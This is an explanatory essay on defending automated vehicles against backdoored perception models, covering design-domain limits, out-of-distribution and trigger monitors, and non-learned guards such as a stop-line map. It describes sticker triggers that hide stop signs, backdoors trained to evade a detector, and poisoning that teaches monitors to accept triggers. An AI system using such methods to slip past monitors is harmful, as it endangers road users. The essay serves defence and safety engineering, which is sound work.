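Engineers write an ODD as a list of conditions and permitted values, such as road type, light, weather and speed. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (Loba, Graubohm and colleagues, 2026) gives an example excerpt for automated trucks that carry goods between logistics hubs, which permits motorways and slip roads and excludes heavy snowfall. ISO 34503 gives engineers a shared vocabulary for such lists.

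While driving, the truck works out the current value of each condition and compares it with the list. If a value isn't permitted, the truck performs a minimal risk manoeuvre, such as pulling over and stopping. Any of these steps can fail even if the others work. The truck may mistake heavy snow for light snow, or recognise the heavy snow but fail to reach a safe stop. Loba and colleagues therefore suggest safety performance indicators for how often the truck misses heavy snowfall and how often its manoeuvres succeed.

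*From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) describes monitors that detect an approaching limit and switch the vehicle to a reduced mode while it is still driving safely. It also cites research showing that when and how a vehicle stops affects how safe the stop is, so a monitor that stops the vehicle too readily also creates danger.

### Why the sticker stays inside the ODD

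Suppose a driverless car has a camera that takes pictures of 1920 by 1080 pixels, and a sticker on a stop sign fills a square of 32 by 32 pixels. The sticker's share of the picture is

(32 × 32) / (1920 × 1080) = 1,024 / 2,073,600 ≈ 0.05%.

Even if the sticker changed each of its pixels by 200 of the 255 brightness levels, the picture's average brightness would change by only 0.1 of a level. The ODD check gives the same result with and without it:

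| Condition | Permitted | Without the sticker | With the sticker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road type | Mapped city streets | City street | City street |
| Light | Daylight | Daylight | Daylight |
| Weather | No snow or thick fog | Dry | Dry |
| Speed | Up to 50 km/h | 45 km/h | 45 km/h |

Listing more conditions in the ODD wouldn't solve this. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, explain that an ODD can only be a coarse description in terms that people use, because the number of possible pixel combinations is practically infinite. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) similarly notes that nobody can list every conceivable traffic situation. The developer could add "no stickers on signs" to the ODD, but the car would then need a reliable sticker detector, and the developer would still have to argue that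 the exclusion is safe, as UL 4600 requires.

The car stays inside its ODD whether the trigger is large or small, but each size has a drawback for the attacker. If the camera's view is 60 degrees wide, a Post-it note fills 32 pixels only from about four metres away, which is too late to start braking. To look that large from 15 metres, the sticker has to be about 30 centimetres wide, and people may notice it. The attacker can instead train the model to respond to a few pixels, but such a trigger is probably less reliable.

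### Restrictions that do help

Some triggers are conditions that an ODD can exclude. *DeBackdoor* (2025) describes an attack in which a network misclassifies a ram only when it is standing in a green meadow. A car's model might similarly miss stop signs only when it is snowing. If the developer excludes snow from the ODD and the car detects 98% of snowfalls, the backdoor can act only in the other 2%, even though nobody knows the backdoor exists.

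An attacker who knows the ODD will choose a trigger that occurs within it, and an ODD is hard to keep secret when customers need to know where and when the service runs. The restriction is more useful when a supplier sells the same model to many carmakers, because the attacker then has to choose one trigger for all of them, and that trigger may fall outside an unusually narrow ODD.

An ODD can also exclude the object the model fails to see. Motorways don't have stop signs, so the sticker backdoor would be harmless for most of the trucks' journey, although a slip road might end at a stop sign. But a backdoor that hides other vehicles would still work on the motorway.

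Controlled sites also help because strangers can't easily place objects there. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, suggest that a driverless shuttle bus could run on its own isolated track instead of sharing a road. Their reason is that the shuttle would no longer need sophisticated perception, but a fence around the track would also keep out people who might put up stickers that act as triggers. It wouldn't stop an employee from doing so, and staff may bring a trigger in themselves if it is a logo on a delivered parcel.

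Lower speeds reduce the harm whatever the cause. A car's kinetic energy rises with the square of its speed, so at 30 km/h it has 36% of the energy it has at 50 km/h. It also needs less room to stop. Suppose the car misses a stop sign and its radar then detects another vehicle 10 metres ahead. If it brakes at 8 metres per second squared with no reaction delay, it stops from 30 km/h in about 4 metres, but from 50 km/h it hits the other vehicle at about 21 km/h.

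### Monitors that look for unusual inputs

Since a list of conditions can't describe the sticker, a developer might add an out-of-distribution detector, a monitor that flags any picture unlike the training data. It scores each input and raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold.

The simplest score uses the network's own confidence. A network that sorts pictures into classes gives each class a probability, and Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2022), in *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks*, turn the highest one into an anomaly score:

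A(x) = 1 − max P(class | x).

If the network is 97% sure it sees a stop sign, the score is 0.03. If its best guess has a probability of 40%, the score is 0.60, and a monitor with a threshold of 0.20 raises an alarm. The researchers tested this score and two refinements of it on photographs from an unfamiliar collection. When they set the threshold to catch 95% of those photographs, the monitors also rejected 46% to 72% of the familiar ones.

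This score is a poor defence against a backdoor. The BadNets network was 95% confident when it misread the stop sign that had a Post-it on it, which gives a score of 0.05, too low to raise an alarm.

Other detectors look inside the network, where each picture becomes a long list of numbers h. Engineers collect these lists for many clean pictures and calculate their average μ and their covariance Σ, which describes how the numbers vary together. The score for a new picture is its Mahalanobis distance from the average:

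d(h) = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)).

For a single number, the score is the distance from the average in standard deviations. If clean pictures average 10 with a standard deviation of 2, a picture with the value 16 scores 3. Even a tiny sticker may get a high score, because the network has learned to react strongly to it.

#### Do they catch triggers?

In *IDEA*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of detector on a model that operates computer screens. They planted five types of visual trigger and trained the detector on clean examples. With a threshold that flagged about 5% of clean steps, the distance score flagged 98% to 100% of the steps on which a trigger had worked. When false alarms were limited to 1%, it still detected a patch in a fixed corner of the screen, but it failed on a patch that appeared in random places and made the model click on it, because that trigger left the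 network's internal state too close to normal.

Results for single-image classifiers are also encouraging. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Overlap Index* (2024) reports a detector that caught more than 96% of triggered images for most triggers, with a 5% false-alarm rate. The detector needed only ten clean images per class to learn from.

Cars need object detectors, which find many things in one picture, and older methods for detecting backdoors at test time do badly on these models. In *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared six methods on synthetic traffic-sign scenes. The five existing methods had average AUCs between 0.47 and 0.65, where 0.5 is guessing, and the team's new method reached 0.91.

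Part of the new method suits the sticker example well, because it looks for triggers that make objects disappear. It pastes a clean picture of a stop sign at many places in the camera image and checks whether the detector finds it. Near the trigger, the detector misses the pasted sign too. But the recommended settings require roughly 80 extra runs of the detector for every picture, which is a lot for a moving car. Another part of the method also flags ordinary stop signs as suspicious, because networks recognise their uniform shape and colour almost as rigidly as a trigger, so the researchers had to add a filter for them.

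An attacker who knows the method can largely defeat it. When Zhang and colleagues trained a backdoor to evade their own test, one version still made objects disappear 75% of the time while the test's AUC fell to 0.58.

#### The price of false alarms

A car that checks one picture a second would have 36 false alarms an hour at a 1% false-alarm rate, and 180 at 5%. The car can't stop each time, so the developer has to make it wait for several alarms in a row before stopping, or choose a milder response, such as slowing down.

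In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) measured this drawback for a network that finds runways, the kind of system for which EASA asks for ODD monitoring. Their first monitor checked the aircraft's position and attitude against the ODD. Another measured each image's brightness, saturation, visual complexity and number of edges, and rejected images with extreme values. The last compared the network's internal signals with those from correct detections in training. The network was wrong on 20.2% of the 2,212 test images.

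| Monitor | Wrong results caught (share of all images) | Correct results rejected (share of all images) |
|---|---|---|
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.9% |
| Picture properties | 4.1% | 15.0% |
| Internal signals | 4.0% | 6.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 31.1% |

Together the monitors caught about half of the errors, but they also needlessly rejected nearly a third of all images. When the researchers added mild random noise to the images, the second monitor caught every error but rejected almost every image. Dario and colleagues conclude that such monitors still reject too much for safety-critical use.

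These tests involved accidental errors, and a trigger as small as the white squares beside the runway would probably be harder to catch.

### When the monitor learned from the same pictures

A monitor learns what is normal from examples, which developers usually take from the network's training data. If an attacker has poisoned that data, the monitor may learn to classify the trigger as normal.

One common detector scores a new picture by its distance from, say, its tenth-closest training picture. If 43 of 8,612 training pictures show stop signs with the sticker, a new picture of such a sign has at least ten close neighbours, so it gets a low score and passes. A detector based on the average of all the training pictures may do better, because 43 pictures barely change that average.

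The third runway monitor has a related weakness, because it learns from detections that matched the training labels. The network's wrong answers on poisoned images match the false labels, so the monitor learns to accept those answers.

A second network can fail in the same way. *SpecGuard* compares a language model's output with a smaller model's prediction of it, and treats disagreement as a warning. If the smaller model has learned the same response to the trigger, the two agree and the warning signal weakens or even reverses.

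Developers can avoid most of this by training the monitor on pictures they have collected themselves. Kou's team did something similar with a separate set of clean examples. The monitor is then worth having, though the 2025 survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* calls runtime monitoring "a layer, not a fix", because an alarm leaves the backdoor in place.

### Trusting the learned component as little as possible

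Bloomfield and Rushby assume that the learned component will sometimes fail. Testing alone can't establish the very low failure rates that cars and aircraft need, so engineers also have to understand how a critical component works. Nobody understands a large neural network well enough, so Bloomfield and Rushby want engineers to trust it as little as possible and to surround it with simpler components that engineers can understand and check.

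They call such a component a guard. It checks what the system is about to do and intervenes if the action is unsafe. The strongest guards use no machine learning, either to observe the world or to choose a response. For example, a drone may have to stay within a certain block of airspace. A conventional navigation system tracks the drone's position and can take over the controls at the boundary. While this guard works, no backdoor in the drone's neural network can take the drone outside that airspace.

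This approach avoids the main weakness of the monitors, because it doesn't depend on recognising the trigger or on knowing why the network failed.

One guard is rarely enough, because a simple guard tends to intervene crudely. Bloomfield and Rushby cite nuclear power stations, which use several layers. An ordinary control system runs the reactor efficiently. If the reactor drifts towards its limits, a second system corrects it while it keeps running. If that fails, a third system shuts the reactor down. The safety claim rests on this third system, while the second makes expensive and disruptive shutdowns rare.

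#### A map as a guard against the sticker

For the stop sign, the guard can be a map of known stop lines, which works even if the camera misses the sign.

Suppose the car is travelling at 50 km/h and normally brakes at 2 metres per second squared, so it starts to brake about 48 metres before the line. The guard calculates the highest speed from which the car could still stop by braking a little harder, at 3 metres per second squared. At a distance of d metres from the line, that speed in metres per second is

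v = √(2 × 3 × d).

A car travelling at 50 km/h reaches this limit about 32 metres before the line. If the camera model has detected the sign, the car has already slowed to about 41 km/h by then and the guard does nothing. If the sticker has kept the model from detecting it, the car is still doing 50 km/h and the guard brakes, so the passengers feel a firmer stop than usual.

The map has to be independent of the camera model. If the carmaker builds it by running the same model over recorded drives, the map will lack any sign that had a sticker on it that day. Automatic updates are a less obvious risk. If the software deletes a sign from the map after 20 cars in a row fail to detect it, one sticker would get the sign deleted, and the next car would drive through. The carmaker can prevent this by having a person confirm every deletion.

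The guard also depends on the car's position. If the car loses its satellite signal and can't work out its position another way, it should treat this as leaving the ODD. An ODD rule works well here because the car can detect that it has lost its position, whereas it can't detect a trigger sticker.

### When there is no simpler check

The main objection to this approach is that a map records only things that stay put. It can't show that a child has run into the road or whether a traffic light is red. For most of what a car has to detect, there is no simple, independent source of the right answer, which is why engineers used a neural network. Bloomfield and Rushby accept this and describe a choice between crude guards that engineers can fully check and better guards that rely on machine learning and so can't be fully checked.

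Automatic emergency braking, the obvious crude safeguard, would be a poor replacement for the map. It can work without identifying an object, as long as its radar detects something solid in the way. But Bloomfield and Rushby cite American Automobile Association tests in which current systems helped somewhat against rear-end collisions and not at all against sideways collisions at junctions, the kind a car is likely to have if it misses a stop sign.

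Crude guards can also create hazards in ordinary driving. If there is a cardboard box in the road, the main system may correctly drive over it, while the emergency system detects an unknown obstacle and brakes hard. The driver behind may not react in time. A middle layer can reduce this problem by changing lanes early, but it needs good perception, which usually requires another neural network.

A second network gives less certain protection than a map. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that nobody can verify that two networks fail independently, because some scenes are hard for every system, even without poisoned data.

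The way the car combines its sensor data also matters. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Arizona. Its sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and never correctly predicted her path. A backdoored camera model could do similar damage if the software let the model's failure to detect an object override a radar detection. A guard should therefore be able to brake on its own evidence.

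Bloomfield and Rushby's most useful idea is to divide the ODD into smaller "micro-ODDs", each with a suitable guard. In dense traffic, the guard might be a forward radar with emergency braking. On a motorway, it might use a conventionally programmed camera system to look further ahead and control the speed. A separate component has to recognise which situation the car is in, but this is much simpler than understanding the whole scene and may not require machine learning.

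A developer worried about planted triggers could go further and limit the ODD to what the guards can handle. The car would drive only on streets where someone had recently checked the map of stop signs, and only slowly enough to stop for a pedestrian detected by radar. The operator would also have to keep the car off streets with roadworks until someone had added any temporary signs to the map. The service would be slower and cover fewer streets than the camera model's test results seem to justify, and a competitor that trusted its model more would have a commercial advantage as long as nobody used a trigger.
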